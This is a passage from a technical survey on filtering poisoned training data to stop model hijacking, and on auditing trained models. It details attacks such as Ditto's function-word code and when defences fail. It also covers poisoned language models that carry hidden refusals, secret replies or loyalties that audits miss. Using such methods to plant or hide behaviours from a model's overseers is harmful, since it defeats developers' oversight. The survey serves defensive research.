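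Clean data is expensive to collect and check, and an owner with enough to train a classifier could ignore the rest of the data. Estimating a class centre takes much less. In the example with 512 features, the average of 100 clean images would miss the true centre by about 2.3, which would raise the typical distance of a clean image only from 22.6 to 22.7. An owner might therefore need around 1,000 trusted images, 100 for each of the ten classes, to filter the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. The features also have to come from a network that the attacker hasn't influenced, and 1,000 images are too few to train a good one. The owner could instead use a public pretrained network if they trust its source.

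Trusted centres help most when there is a lot of poison, as there is in hijacking. Koh and colleagues compared attacks that accounted for the movement of the centres with attacks that did not. On MNIST-1-7, with 30 poisons per 100 clean examples, attacks that accounted for the movement added 7.5 points of error, while the others added only 1.1. With three per 100, the centres hardly moved and the difference was small. Trusted centres would therefore have done little to stop their main attacks, which relied on staying inside the threshold.

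The other reply is to measure distance in features that separate poison from clean data more sharply. *TraceGuard* uses agreement between several features to rank how suspicious examples are. When models were trained on the filtered data, attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time in 17 of 19 test configurations, and at most 1% of the time in 13. These tests used other kinds of poisoning, so they show that better features can help a filter, but not that such features would expose a hidden second task.

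Zhang and colleagues' experiments give some reason to think a defender's network might pick up the signal. Their attack also worked when the victim was AlexNet, an older image network, which scored 66% to 67% on the Yelp reviews. It worked about as well when they built the Blender with different feature extractors. A signal that so many networks can learn is probably not specific to one of them. However, the victims learned the signal by training on thousands of labelled samples, and a network that hasn't trained on any may treat it as noise.

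## Filters that look for clusters and outlying directions

In the example with 512 features, a hidden text moved one feature by 5 but barely changed the sample's distance from the class centre. A filter would do better if it could find that one feature. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) looks for it by computing the direction in which a class varies most. Other filters look for groups of examples. Activation Clustering splits each class in two, and Deep k-NN compares each example's label with the labels of its neighbours.

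These filters were originally tested on backdoors or targeted poisoning. Nobody seems to have published a test of any of them on model hijacking, so the predictions below about camouflaged samples are inferred from how the filters work.

### The direction in which a class varies most

Spectral Signatures begins by training a network on the untrusted data. For each class, the defender takes every example's features from one of the later layers and subtracts the class average μ. The defender then finds the direction v along which the remaining differences are largest, known as the top singular vector. If F stands for the network's features, the score of an example x is

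((F(x) − μ) · v)²

The filter drops the highest-scoring examples in every class, and the defender trains a new network on the rest.

Suppose a sixth of the images in the class from the 512-feature example are poisons, as in the hijacked CIFAR-10 classifier that rates reviews. The variance is about 4.5 along the feature that the text moves and 1 along every other feature, so v points along the moved feature. Dropping every image with a score above 6.25 would remove about 95% of the poisons and 5% of the clean images. Distance from the centre separated the two groups much less well.

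The network has to learn the attack before the filter can find it. When Tran and colleagues applied their method to raw pixels, the signal was too weak, but with learned features the method worked well on simple backdoors. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. In their main results, the filter missed at most 7 of the 500. It did worst with 250 poisoned images and the weakest backdoor, missing 57, but after retraining, that backdoor worked on only 2.0% of triggered images, down from 74.2%. The filter also worked on a class that merged cats and dogs, where the difference between the two animals could have hidden the poison.

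Tran and colleagues prove that the method works under certain conditions. Let ε be the share of poisons in the class, Δ the distance between the average features of the poisoned and clean examples, and σ² the most that either group varies in any direction. If ε is less than one half and

Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε

then some cutoff along v separates the groups, with less than a share ε of each on the wrong side. When one example in 20 is poison, the averages have to be about eleven standard deviations apart. When one in six is, six standard deviations are enough. The filter can also work below this limit, as it does in the 512-feature example, where the gap is only five.

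These filters can miss poisons whose features are close to those of clean data. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested Spectral Signatures on poisons with correct labels and no visible trigger. The defender knew which class to search. That class had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the defender flagged 135. The filter found none of the poisons for most pairs of classes and about half of them in the best case.

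### Splitting each class in two

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) also train a network on the untrusted data. They take the features from its last hidden layer, compress them to ten numbers per example, and use k-means to divide each class into two clusters. The idea is that the network uses different information to assign the same label to poisoned and clean examples, and the features should reflect this.

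K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender needs a rule for recognising poison. The simplest rule uses cluster size. Clean classes usually split fairly evenly, and the most uneven split was 70 to 30, so a cluster with much less than 30% of the class is suspicious. The defender has to guess the largest share of a class that could be poison.

Another rule uses the silhouette score, which is high when the clusters are compact and far apart. Chen and colleagues suggest treating the smaller cluster as poison when the score exceeds a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. However, one class of road signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

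They found a third rule, exclusionary reclassification, the most reliable. The defender trains a new network without the suspected cluster, then uses it to classify the excluded examples. Let l be the number classified as their training label and p the number classified as the most common other class. The cluster counts as poison if l/p is below a threshold, normally 1. Each test requires another training run.

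On handwritten digits with 10% of every class poisoned, Activation Clustering sorted 99.97% of the images correctly, and it did about as well at 33%. Clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly. In another test, Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with altered 4s, 5s and 6s, and the method still sorted 99.9% correctly. Both results are encouraging for detecting hijacking, which poisons several classes at once and uses containers from many classes.

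Later studies report much lower scores for some attacks. In *RPP* (2026), Spectral Signatures caught 93.1% of the poisons from BadNets, a backdoor with a simple patch, but only 12.1% of those from Narcissus. Activation Clustering caught 97.8% of the BadNets poisons and 9.3% of the Narcissus ones. Results also depend on the set-up. In *CSC*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) caught only 38.2% of BadNets poisons with Spectral Signatures. For WaNet, a backdoor that warps the image, Activation Clustering caught 23.1% in one study and 96.5% in the other.

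### When poison makes up half of a class

Once a hijacked network learns its second task, the camouflaged samples in a class could form the kind of group that both filters look for. They could also merge with the clean images, as hijacking samples did in the feature plot from *Osmosis Distillation*.

Even if the poisoned and clean examples stay in separate groups, the filters work only when the poisoned group is smaller. If ε is the poisoned fraction of the class and Δ is the distance between the group averages, the class average is εΔ from the clean group's average and (1 − ε)Δ from the poisoned group's. Spectral Signatures squares these distances, so both groups get the same score when ε is one half.

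*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) tested both filters near that point. Tamang put a white patch on CIFAR-10 images from nine classes and labeled them all as the tenth. Tamang scored Spectral Signatures by the chance that a random poisoned image ranks above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Because the images were ranked within each class, even a perfect filter would score below 1, and the table includes an estimate of that limit.

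| Poisoning rate | Poison share of the target class | Clean score from the gap | Poison score from the gap | Spectral Signatures | Perfect filter | Poisons caught by Activation Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.01Δ² | 0.83Δ² | 0.934 | 0.96 | 91.6% |
| 5% | 33% | 0.11Δ² | 0.44Δ² | 0.811 | 0.85 | 96.0% |
| 10% | 50% | 0.25Δ² | 0.25Δ² | 0.545 | 0.78 | 0% |

Spectral Signatures came close to the limit until poisoned images made up half of the class, when it did little better than guessing. Activation Clustering failed because Tamang ignored any cluster containing more than 35% of its class, to avoid flagging clean classes. At the highest poisoning rate, Activation Clustering flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of five runs, while the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time.

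In the text-hiding attack on CIFAR-10, one sample in six is poisoned, well below half. The digit attack by Salem and colleagues comes close to half, with poisons making up 44% of each class, and a filter that flags only clusters smaller than 35% of a class would let them all through. In the affected STL-10 classes, two-thirds of the samples are poisoned. The gap between the two groups would therefore add 0.44Δ² to the scores of real photographs but only 0.11Δ² to those of camouflaged samples, so Spectral Signatures would tend to remove the photographs. Activation Clustering would also flag the photographs if it selected the smaller cluster.

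Exclusionary reclassification does not depend on size, but hijacking could still make its result ambiguous. With a backdoor, the new network usually assigns the poisons left out of its training to their original class, so l/p is close to zero. Disguised one-star reviews have containers from all ten classes. If the new network classified them by their pictures, it would assign about a tenth of them to each class, and the ratio would be close to the threshold of 1. It might instead classify them as two-star reviews, which it would still have learned to recognise from another class. The ratio would then be low enough to identify them as poison.

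The rule could also reject clean data. If the defender set aside the real aeroplane photographs, the only training images still labelled "airplane" would be disguised reviews. A network trained on the remaining images would probably classify real aeroplanes as birds or ships, so the photographs would fail the test.

A filter that uses clusters may still work when most of the images in a class are poisoned. *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (2023) reports a method that caught more than 98% of the poisons and removed at most 1.3% of the clean images in tests on four backdoors at a poisoning rate of 30%. If all the poisons had the same label, as is usual for these attacks, they outnumbered that class's clean CIFAR-10 images by about three to one.

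### Comparing labels with neighbours

*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes Deep k-NN, a filter that uses a network trained on clean data. For each untrusted example, the filter finds the k nearest neighbours in the network's features. It drops the example unless its label is the most common among those neighbours, or tied for most common.

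Suppose an attacker alters two photographs of frogs so that their features surround those of a target aeroplane. With k = 3, each poison's three nearest neighbours are the other poison and two real aeroplanes, so the filter drops both poisons. In general, the poisons can't form a majority if k is more than twice their number. If k is very large, the neighbours include examples from other classes, which makes the filter drop clean examples. Peri and colleagues recommend a k between one and two times the size of the largest class. They also suggest copying examples from small classes until all classes are the same size, so that a small class isn't outvoted.

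In tests on two types of targeted attack, the filter removed 799 of 800 Feature Collision poisons and 0.6% of the clean images. It also removed all 510 poisons from Convex Polytope, an attack that surrounds the target with poisons, but discarded 4.3% of the clean images. These totals come from many separate attacks, each with only 50 or 5 poisons.

*Bullseye Polytope* (2020) found that Deep k-NN usually failed when the poisons outnumbered the clean examples of the target's true class. Most of a poison's neighbours were then other poisons with the same label, so the vote favoured that label.

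Hijacking might not have this effect, because its poisons have several labels. In the poisoned STL-10 data, if the clean network ignores the hidden text, it will place reviews disguised as trucks among the real trucks. There are 500 real trucks and about 500 of these reviews, but the reviews are divided among five labels, with about 100 each. "Truck" is still the most common label, so Deep k-NN would drop most of the reviews with other labels, even though poisons are the majority in the affected classes.

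The filter would keep the roughly one-tenth of camouflaged samples whose labels match their pictures. The model would probably learn little about the second task from these, since it can already predict the label from the picture. The defender would still need a large enough k, because a sample's closest neighbours are near-copies of the same container with labels split almost evenly five ways.

Deep k-NN may keep the poisoned examples if the network it uses responds to the hidden text. For example, VGG11, the network that guided the Blender's training, might group one-star reviews together. Their neighbours would then all have the label "airplane", so Deep k-NN would keep them. The same could happen if the defender trained the network on the poisoned data. Deep k-NN therefore works best with a network that has not learned the second task, whereas Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering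 need one that has.

### Catching clusters early in training

Shi, Guo and colleagues look for poisoned examples early in training. They argue that a network learns a backdoor trigger faster than the ordinary features of an image, so the poisoned examples soon form a separate cluster. After each of the first ten epochs, their method, Cluster Segregation Concealment, uses t-SNE to reduce the features of the whole training set to fewer dimensions. It then groups them with DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins points in dense regions and doesn't require the number of clusters in advance.

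The pseudocode treats every cluster except the largest as suspicious. This requires the clean images from all classes to form one large cluster, which becomes less likely as the network learns to separate the classes. The method keeps the suspicious images but relabels them as an extra class. It then retrains only the last layer, so that the trigger leads to the extra class instead of the one the attacker chose.

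Shi, Guo and colleagues tested the method on twelve backdoors and four datasets. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the average attack success rate from 96.55% to 0.02%, while accuracy fell from 94.66% to 94.37%. It caught between 84.6% and 100% of the poisoned images, depending on the attack, and at least 98.2% of the images it flagged were poisoned.

This method could in principle find several hijacking clusters because it does not assume that all the poison is in one class. If it worked, the model would assign disguised queries to the extra class, which would deny the attacker an answer and alert the owner. But the network may take longer to learn a star rating hidden in a photograph than a trigger, so after ten epochs it might still group the samples by container and form no separate cluster.

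*DIFT*, a 2026 conference paper by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, applies a similar idea to contrastive learning, which trains a network on unlabelled images to give two altered copies of one image similar features and to keep different images apart. Backdoor poisons tend to cluster, so DIFT looks for images that are unusually close to their kth nearest neighbour.

Some clean images are also in crowded regions, so DIFT compares the suspects with ten trusted images per class and clears those close to any class. It repeats the search after each epoch, keeping only images flagged every time, until the list stops changing. It then adds similar images that the search missed. Finally, DIFT trains the network to spread the flagged images apart and continues normal training without them.

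Zhu and colleagues used three backdoor attacks, each with a 1% poisoning rate. For one of them, on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR training, DIFT cut the attack's success rate from 99.0% to 2.0%, while accuracy fell from 87.4% to 87.0%. Without the step that spreads the poisoned examples apart, the backdoor still worked 86.4% of the time. Removing poison partway through training may therefore be too late, which is also a concern for EPIC after its warm-up.

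DIFT does not transfer directly to the hijacking attacks on classifiers, because those attacks rely on a label mapping and contrastive learning has no labels. Its search for crowded regions might find the near-copies of each container. But if the features mostly reflected how the pictures look, these copies would be close to the trusted images, and DIFT would treat them as clean.

### Guessing how much to remove

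The older filters need an estimate of how much poison the data contains. Spectral Signatures removes 1.5 times the estimated number of poisons from every class. If one CIFAR-10 class contains 500 poisons and the defender estimates correctly, the filter removes 7,500 images across the ten classes, at least 7,000 of them clean. A low estimate leaves poison behind. If each affected class contains 1,000 camouflaged samples and the defender estimates 250, at least 625 would remain in each.

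A correct guess would be even worse for STL-10, because the filter would then be set to drop 1,500 examples per class. Affected classes have 1,500 examples and untouched ones have 500, so it would delete the entire training set.

*TraceGuard* describes a filter for image-text pairs that works out from the data how much to remove. The filter uses public networks to compute six measures, such as how often a phrase recurs and whether similar images have similar captions. It combines these into five rankings and counts how many rankings place each example in the top 10%.

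The filter then chooses what fraction of the data to drop. For each candidate fraction p, it takes that fraction of the examples from the top of one ranking and computes the contrast c, which is their average count minus the average count of all the other examples. It picks the fraction with the highest p(c − 2), provided that c is at least 1. The following numbers are invented.

| Fraction p | Contrast c | p(c − 2) |
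|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5 | 0.075 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 0.12 |
| 20% | 2.4 | 0.08 |

Here the filter would start with 10%, then look for shared phrases or sudden gaps in the measures that might define a better set.

Across 19 attacks, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean examples. Against one backdoor with 20% poison, it reduced the attack success rate to 4.0%, compared with 97.6% for a version that always dropped 5%. But it missed the poison at all four poisoning rates tested below 5%. It also removed 5–10% of the examples from clean single-source datasets and 20% from a clean mixed-source dataset.

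Hijacking can involve more poison than this rule allows for. Camouflaged samples make up half of the poisoned STL-10 training set. Because the top tenth of each ranking holds only 10% of the data, the contrast can't exceed 2 once the selection covers more than a quarter of the dataset. The later search for shared phrases could enlarge the selection, but class labels provide little text to search.

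*SCR* (2026) also needs no estimate of the poisoning rate, but it does need some clean reference images. On each of three image datasets, it caught more than 99.5% of the poisoned images on average across twelve backdoor attacks and flagged fewer than 2% of the clean images. It assumes that all the poisoned images have the same label and leaves attacks that use several labels to future work. A hidden second task needs at least two labels, and the published attacks of this kind on image classifiers used between five and ten.

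None of these newer filters was tested against an attack that hides a separate task in the model. The most similar recent attack is in *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2026), where the attacker adds examples of an undeclared class under the label of a known one. The model learns to recognise a kind of input that its owner never intended, without any trigger. The proposed defence inspects the trained model and does not need the training data, so its results don't show whether a filter could have found the extra class.

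## Hidden tasks and data filtering in text models

An attacker who hijacks an image classifier can use each of its classes to stand for one answer to the hidden task. A translation model outputs sentences, so the attacker has to hide the answer in the wording. *Two-in-One* (Si, Backes and colleagues, 2023) describes Ditto, an attack that does this with common function words such as "the" and "but". Ditto added a classification task, such as judging whether a film review was positive or negative, to translation and summarisation models.

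The attacker only has to get text into the training data, perhaps by posting it online and waiting for a crawler to collect it. In one hypothetical case, a hijacked translation model also rates the toxicity of messages, and the attacker uses it to run a public competition. As with hijacked image models, the owner could be blamed and would pay the running costs.

### A code made of function words

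Suppose an attacker wants an English-to-German translation model to also classify film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker collects labelled English review sentences and translates them with a public tool such as Google Translate. Si and colleagues randomly split a list of 232 German stopwords (function words) into two sets of 116, one for each label.

Next, a program rewrites each translation to include more words from the right set. It blanks out a word, or inserts a new blank, and asks a version of BERT to suggest what could fill the gap. It gives each resulting sentence the score

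S = (similarity to the original translation) + (words from the right set) / (all words)

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors BERT uses to summarize the two sentences, so it is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. If a swap gives a ten-word sentence a fourth word from the right set, the second term rises from 0.3 to 0.4, so the new sentence scores higher as long as the similarity falls by less than 0.1. The program keeps the best sentence it finds and repeats the process, five times for short film-review sentences and 25 times for full-length reviews.

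One reviewer asked which half of the film *Dragonfly* was worse. In the altered German, "ist" (is) became "wird" (becomes) and "oder" (or) became "aber" (but). The result is ungrammatical, though a German reader could probably guess what it means. The attacker pairs the altered sentence with the original English and adds the pair to the training data.

To use the hijacked translator, the attacker submits an ordinary review and adds up the weights of the function words from each set that appear in the translation. A word's weight is 1 minus its share of all the function words in the original translations, so rarer words count slightly more. A word with a 10% share has a weight of 0.9, and one with a 0.1% share has a weight of 0.999. Because the weights are so close, they mostly just break ties between the word counts.

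With Ditto, the attacker can submit plain text like any customer's, so a filter that screens queries would detect nothing unusual. Hijacked image classifiers, by contrast, failed on undisguised digits. A customer who translated a film review with a model hijacked by Ditto would presumably receive the coded wording too.

### How well the second task works

Si and colleagues presented the attack at the USENIX Security conference in August 2023. They built their translator by fine-tuning a version of BART, a pretrained text model, on 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences. They measured its utility with BLEU, a score for how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. The clean translator scored 28.47.

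| Hijacking task | Classes | Attack success rate | Dedicated model | BLEU of hijacked translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 2 | 84.63% | 94.38% | 28.16 |
| Tweets, by sentiment (TweetEval) | 3 | 55.34% | 69.14% | 28.52 |
| News articles, by subject (AG News) | 4 | 93.30% | 95.10% | 29.01 |
| Does a passage answer a question? (QNLI) | 2 | 82.26% | 92.00% | 28.79 |

Assuming the classes are equal in size, the hijacked translator's advantage over guessing was about 97% of the dedicated model's on news, 78% on film reviews and 61% on tweets. An owner who checked only BLEU would not have detected the attack. A larger version of BART was more vulnerable, with a success rate of 92.20% on film reviews. A translator that learned all three hidden tasks did about as well on each as one that learned only that hidden task.

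The film-review attack used 63,450 poisoned pairs, about 1.4% of the training set. Si and colleagues report the rate as 0.0139%, which is a hundred times too low. The true rate is still far below the 9% that Zhang and colleagues used to hide text tasks in CIFAR-10, but the film-review attack used more than twelve times as many poisons.

Summarisers were also easy to hijack. A hijacked model trained to summarise news articles classified film-review sentences with 89.68% accuracy and full-length reviews with 92.66%, and the quality of its summaries hardly changed. The program altered only the first 30 words or word parts of each poisoned summary.

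The attack was weaker on GPT-2, a language model that continues a text instead of transforming it. The attack scored 67.48%, and GPT-2's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 12.66 to 14.05. Si and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 has more freedom in what it writes and so produces fewer of the coded words.

Si and colleagues also hijacked a news classifier to judge film reviews. This needed no code because the news classes could stand for the verdicts. The classifier judged reviews with 91.28% accuracy, and its accuracy on news fell by only 0.05 points. The poisons were plain film-review sentences with news labels, so a person reading the data would probably notice them, but they might be harder for an automatic filter to detect. If Si and colleagues added all 63,450 sentences to two of the four news classes, and those classes were equal in size, poisons made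 up about half of each. At that share, Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering failed in Tamang's backdoor tests.

Filters that compare examples sharing a label, such as EPIC and distance from a class centre, can't be applied directly to translators and summarisers, because translations and summaries have no labels. A defender would first have to find another way to group the training examples.

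### Damage that a filter could look for

The poisoned translations must contain enough function words from the right set to teach the model the code, but adding them makes the German worse. Si and colleagues varied the number of rewriting rounds for the film-review task, had each hijacked translator translate film reviews, and used BLEU to compare the results with Google Translate's versions.

| Rounds of rewriting | Words altered in the poison | BLEU against Google Translate | Attack success rate |
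|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.31% | 41.88 | 52.98% |
| 3 | 49.17% | 35.83 | 74.20% |
| 5 (main experiments) | 54.74% | 28.34 | 84.63% |
| 7 | 55.73% | 21.68 | 88.88% |
| 10 | 55.12% | 14.88 | 88.76% |

A clean translator scored 28.41 on the same reviews, almost the same as the attacked translator's 28.34 in the main experiments. The translator trained on the most lightly altered poison scored 41.88, probably because the poison had taught it to translate reviews the way Google does. The main attack seems to have undone that improvement, which the comparison with the clean translator doesn't show. The attack therefore lowered the score by at least 13 points compared with a translator that had learned from Google's unaltered sentences.

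An attack that worked well on film reviews thus had to change about half the words in its poison. The attack scored 85.89% with ten function words for each verdict instead of 116. Si and colleagues recommend the smaller set because a long list includes rare words that could make the poison easier to detect. The score fell to 49.54%, no better than guessing, with only one word for each verdict. Common verbs also worked as a code, with a score of 82.68%, so an attacker could easily avoid a filter that looked only for strange function words.

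Longer texts need less distortion. The average similarity between Google's translation and the altered version was 0.544 for film-review sentences, 0.738 for tweets and 0.936 for news. The news attack was also the most successful on translation, even though it changed its sentences the least by this measure. Si and colleagues plotted the altered and unaltered sentences with t-SNE and found that they mixed. They take this as a sign that automatic detection would be hard, though such plots lose a lot of detail.

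### What happened when ONION looked for the poison

Si and colleagues tested one defence, ONION, which other researchers had designed to remove backdoor triggers from text. ONION uses a language model to measure how predictable a sentence is with and without each word, and treats a word as suspicious if removing it makes the sentence more predictable. A random trigger word in an ordinary sentence should stand out this way.

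ONION normally deletes suspicious words. Si and colleagues instead used it to flag whole training examples, based on the German or English text the model would learn to produce. Running it on the full translation dataset would have taken too much computation, so they used 1,000 genuine and 1,000 poisoned examples. They tried four percentiles of the suspicion score as thresholds, and repeated the test on a summariser with poisoned examples made from full-length film reviews.

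| Threshold percentile | Translation: poison flagged | Translation: genuine flagged | Summaries: poison flagged | Summaries: genuine flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 97.1% | 94.8% | 100% | 96.9% |
| 70th | 94.9% | 88.6% | 100% | 69.1% |
| 90th | 84.9% | 72.3% | 100% | 50.6% |
| 95th | 77.2% | 51.1% | 88.2% | 39.7% |

The Ditto paper concludes that the attack can bypass current defences. The translation results support this, because even the highest threshold would remove about 2.3 million genuine pairs to catch 49,000 poisoned ones. The summariser results are less clear. At the 90th percentile, ONION flagged every poisoned summary and half of the genuine ones, so an owner who could spare that much data might have stopped the attack.

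Si and colleagues did not train new hijacked models on the remaining data, so these figures don't show how the models would have performed after filtering. Another of their experiments allows a rough estimate for the translator. At the highest threshold, about 14,500 poisoned pairs would remain. When Si and colleagues used 15,863 poisoned pairs and kept all the genuine data, the attack scored 61.35%. But ONION would also remove half of the genuine data, leaving a poisoning rate of about 0.65%. The run closest to that rate used 31,725 poisoned pairs, and its attack scored 75.80%. After filtering, the attack on the translator might therefore have scored between 61% and 76%, compared with 84.63% before filtering and 50% for guessing.

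A different rule for flagging sentences might have worked better. Si and colleagues also counted the individual words that ONION flagged. At the highest threshold, it flagged 736 words in the 1,000 genuine translations, or about 3% of the words. In the 1,000 poisoned translations, it flagged around 2,060 words, about two-thirds of which were part of the code. The poisoned translations averaged roughly nine words, compared with 24 for the genuine ones, so ONION flagged nearly a quarter of the words in the poison, about eight times the share in genuine text.

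The sentence-level results do not show a gap that large. Si and colleagues describe averaging the suspicion scores in each sentence, but their translation results look more like the result of flagging any sentence with at least one suspicious word. If each word has a 3% chance of looking suspicious, that rule would flag about 52% of 24-word sentences, and ONION flagged 51.1% of the genuine sentences. The rule would also flag long genuine sentences more often just because they contain more words. Ranking sentences by their share of suspicious words might separate the two groups better, at least for film reviews.

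This advantage might not extend to the news task. Si and colleagues tested ONION on the most heavily distorted translation poison, and the news poison stayed much closer to Google's wording. A filter could also check whether each German sentence is a good translation of its English source, which ONION does not do, but they report no such test.

ONION was made to defend against backdoors, but at least one defence, SEEK, now targets hijacking. Zhong and colleagues published it in the journal *Neural Networks* in August 2026.

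### Filters against narrower poisons

Researchers have tested more filters on other language-model poisons, which teach a model to refuse certain questions, favour something or give a secret reply. These behaviours are narrower than a full second task. The results show how particular filters can fail on text, but they can't be used to determine a success rate for hijacking.

In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) trained chatbots to refuse questions about harmless topics, such as a political party. They tested a filter that drops the training examples with the highest loss, on the theory that a model learns clean examples faster than poisoned ones. They fine-tuned the language model Llama-7B for six epochs on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned. Dropping the half of the data with the highest loss removed only 48% of the poisoned examples, about as many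 as random deletion would have.

The filter would have left about 52 poisons among 5,000 examples, so the poisoning rate would have stayed at around 1%. Loss was equally poor at identifying poisons in Yang and colleagues' tests on images. Al Mamun and colleagues suggest that their poisons had ordinary losses because earlier safety training had already taught the model to refuse harmful requests, so it only had to extend this behavior to a new topic.

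Ditto's poison might behave differently because the translation model has not already learned to write "wird" for "ist" when a review is negative. The altered words should therefore have a high loss at the start of training. That loss would fall as the model learned the code, so a loss filter would probably have to act early. Clumsy but genuine translations would also have high losses. No one seems to have published a test of a loss filter on Ditto.

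A standard quality check worked much better against the poison in *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025). This poison is meant to help dataset owners find out whether someone has trained a language model on their data. It teaches the model to answer a secret prompt with a secret reply, neither of which appears in the training data. Less than 0.005% of the training text had to be poison, and the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests.

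Much of the poison was close to gibberish, because Bouaziz and colleagues had not tried to make it look natural. A ready-made classifier that developers use to sort training text by quality rated every poisoned example low. The researchers do not report how much clean text the classifier would also have rejected.

They also suggest filtering by perplexity and report that the poison had an average perplexity of 8.6 under an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but they give no figure for clean text. Fluent English can score in that range and near-gibberish should score far higher, so the reported number may be a logarithm. This figure is therefore weak support for the filter.

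Ditto's poison lies between these two cases. It is more fluent than the strings in *Winter Soldier*, but it contains visible errors. One summary says a film "was first released on 1967". In another, the program changed the character Wang Lung's name to "Wang Ma", apparently because "ma" was on its list of function words. Si and colleagues argue that such errors would not alarm an owner, since text from the internet is full of mistakes. A quality filter strict enough to remove Ditto's poison might therefore discard a lot of genuine text, as ONION did.

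A better-hidden poison can defeat many filters. The one in *Phantom Transfer* got past 11 defences, including Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures. Draganov and colleagues advise developers to audit trained models and examine their inner workings in addition to filtering data.

### Auditing the trained model as well

An audit looks for bad behaviour in the finished model, so it can still succeed when every poisoned example has passed the filter. Draganov and colleagues tried several audits on their own poisoned models, which had a hidden preference. In one, the auditor asked the model directly what it liked, and a second model judged whether something was wrong with the answers. The judge flagged a problem in every evaluation of the simpler attack, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model.

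Petri, a tool in which one language model questions another over several steps, gave the poisoned and clean models similar scores. Direct questioning became much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Because their own audits were unreliable, Draganov and colleagues recommend audits as an addition to other defences.

Al Mamun and colleagues had even less success with PEFTGuard, a tool that inspects adapters, the small add-ons developers use to customise language models. They trained it on examples of their attack that used different refusal topics from those in the test. It still classified all ten of their poisoned adapters as clean, although it detected adapters poisoned by other attacks.

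Al Mamun and colleagues also tested a detector that monitors a model's internal activity while it answers. They trained it on refusals about one topic and tested it on refusals about another. Its reported accuracy was between 5% and 13%, compared with 98% to 100% on older attacks. The low figures are probably the share of refused prompts it caught, since a detector that was wrong nine times out of ten on a balanced test could be made accurate by reversing its answers. They attribute the failure to the detector not having been trained on the new topic. An auditor looking for a hijacking task would have a similar problem, because they would not know what the task was.

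*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note from the research organisation Forethought, suggests a way to combine filters and audits. Forethought is concerned with "secret loyalties", in which someone trains a powerful AI system to serve their interests without its developer knowing. It expects such attacks to become potentially catastrophic only when AI systems match human experts at AI research.

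In its preferred scenario, called Plan A, an AI company prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model for another, audits each model after training, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all the training data. The company can then filter the recorded data before training, use it to guide the audits, or do both. The record also makes it harder for an attacker to add data that bypasses the filter.

Plan B omits the record, and Plan C includes only the audits. In January 2026, Forethought suspected that the leading AI companies were still at Plan C. It would put about 55% of new research effort into Plan B, because companies may not build the record in time, and 40% into Plan A, which it considers the better long-term solution.

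Forethought also proposes a way to test the combination. A team of defenders commits to a set of filters and audits, and a team of attackers then tries to get a poisoned model past them. If the attackers succeed, they keep their method unchanged while the defenders try to improve. Later rounds can give the attackers more power, for example by letting them practise against the filter. If practice helps them a lot, Forethought suggests that companies restrict access to details of how their filters work. Filters for hijacking have not yet been tested this way.

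The record could be especially useful against a hidden second task because it could show an auditor which kinds of text to test. Someone auditing a translator might otherwise test news, contracts and letters and never try film reviews. If the record showed that one source had supplied tens of thousands of review sentences, the auditor could translate some new reviews with both the suspect model and a trusted one. If the function words in the suspect translations revealed whether a review was positive much more reliably than those in the trusted translations, the suspect model would probably be using Ditto's code.

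In hijacked image classifiers, the second task works only on disguised inputs, which an auditor could not make without the attacker's hiding network. But the stored training set would already contain thousands of them. The auditor could train a second model without the examples from a doubtful source, then run both models on those examples. If the original model consistently labelled pictures of trucks, dogs and ships as "airplane" and the second model did not, the auditor would have a group of images to investigate, even if the filter had let them all through.

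## How much poison must go, and what removal costs in clean accuracy

A filter can stop a hijacking without finding every camouflaged sample, as long as it removes enough of them that the model fails to learn the second task. No published experiment seems to have measured how many must be removed by running a filter at several strengths and retraining a hijacked model each time. But the researchers who designed the attacks also ran them with fewer poisons, and their results give a rough idea.

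### How much poison an attack can lose

Salem and colleagues hid a digit task in CIFAR-10 classifiers using between 10,000 and 40,000 camouflaged samples. The attack success rate was 99% with either number, so removing three-quarters of the 40,000 samples would not have weakened the second task. A hidden face task needed more samples, and its success rate fell from 73.7% with 40,000 to 63.2% with 20,000.

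Zhang and colleagues ran their Yelp attack on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 to 10,000 samples. Success was below 60% with 2,500 samples and did not improve beyond 5,000. Si and colleagues cut the poison in their film-review attack on a translator to a half, a quarter and a tenth of the original amount.

The last column of the table shows how much of the attacker's gain over chance remained after each cut. Chance is 10% for digits, 20% for star ratings and 50% for film reviews. For faces, the table uses 12.5%, which is a little low because the eight classes differ in size.

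| Hidden task | Poisons | Share of full amount | Attack success rate | Gain over guessing kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 40,000 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Digits | 10,000 | 25% | 99% | 100% |
| Faces | 40,000 | 100% | 73.7% | 100% |
| Faces | 20,000 | 50% | 63.2% | 83% |
| Yelp ratings | 5,000 | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Yelp ratings | 2,500 | 50% | Below 60% | Below 83% |
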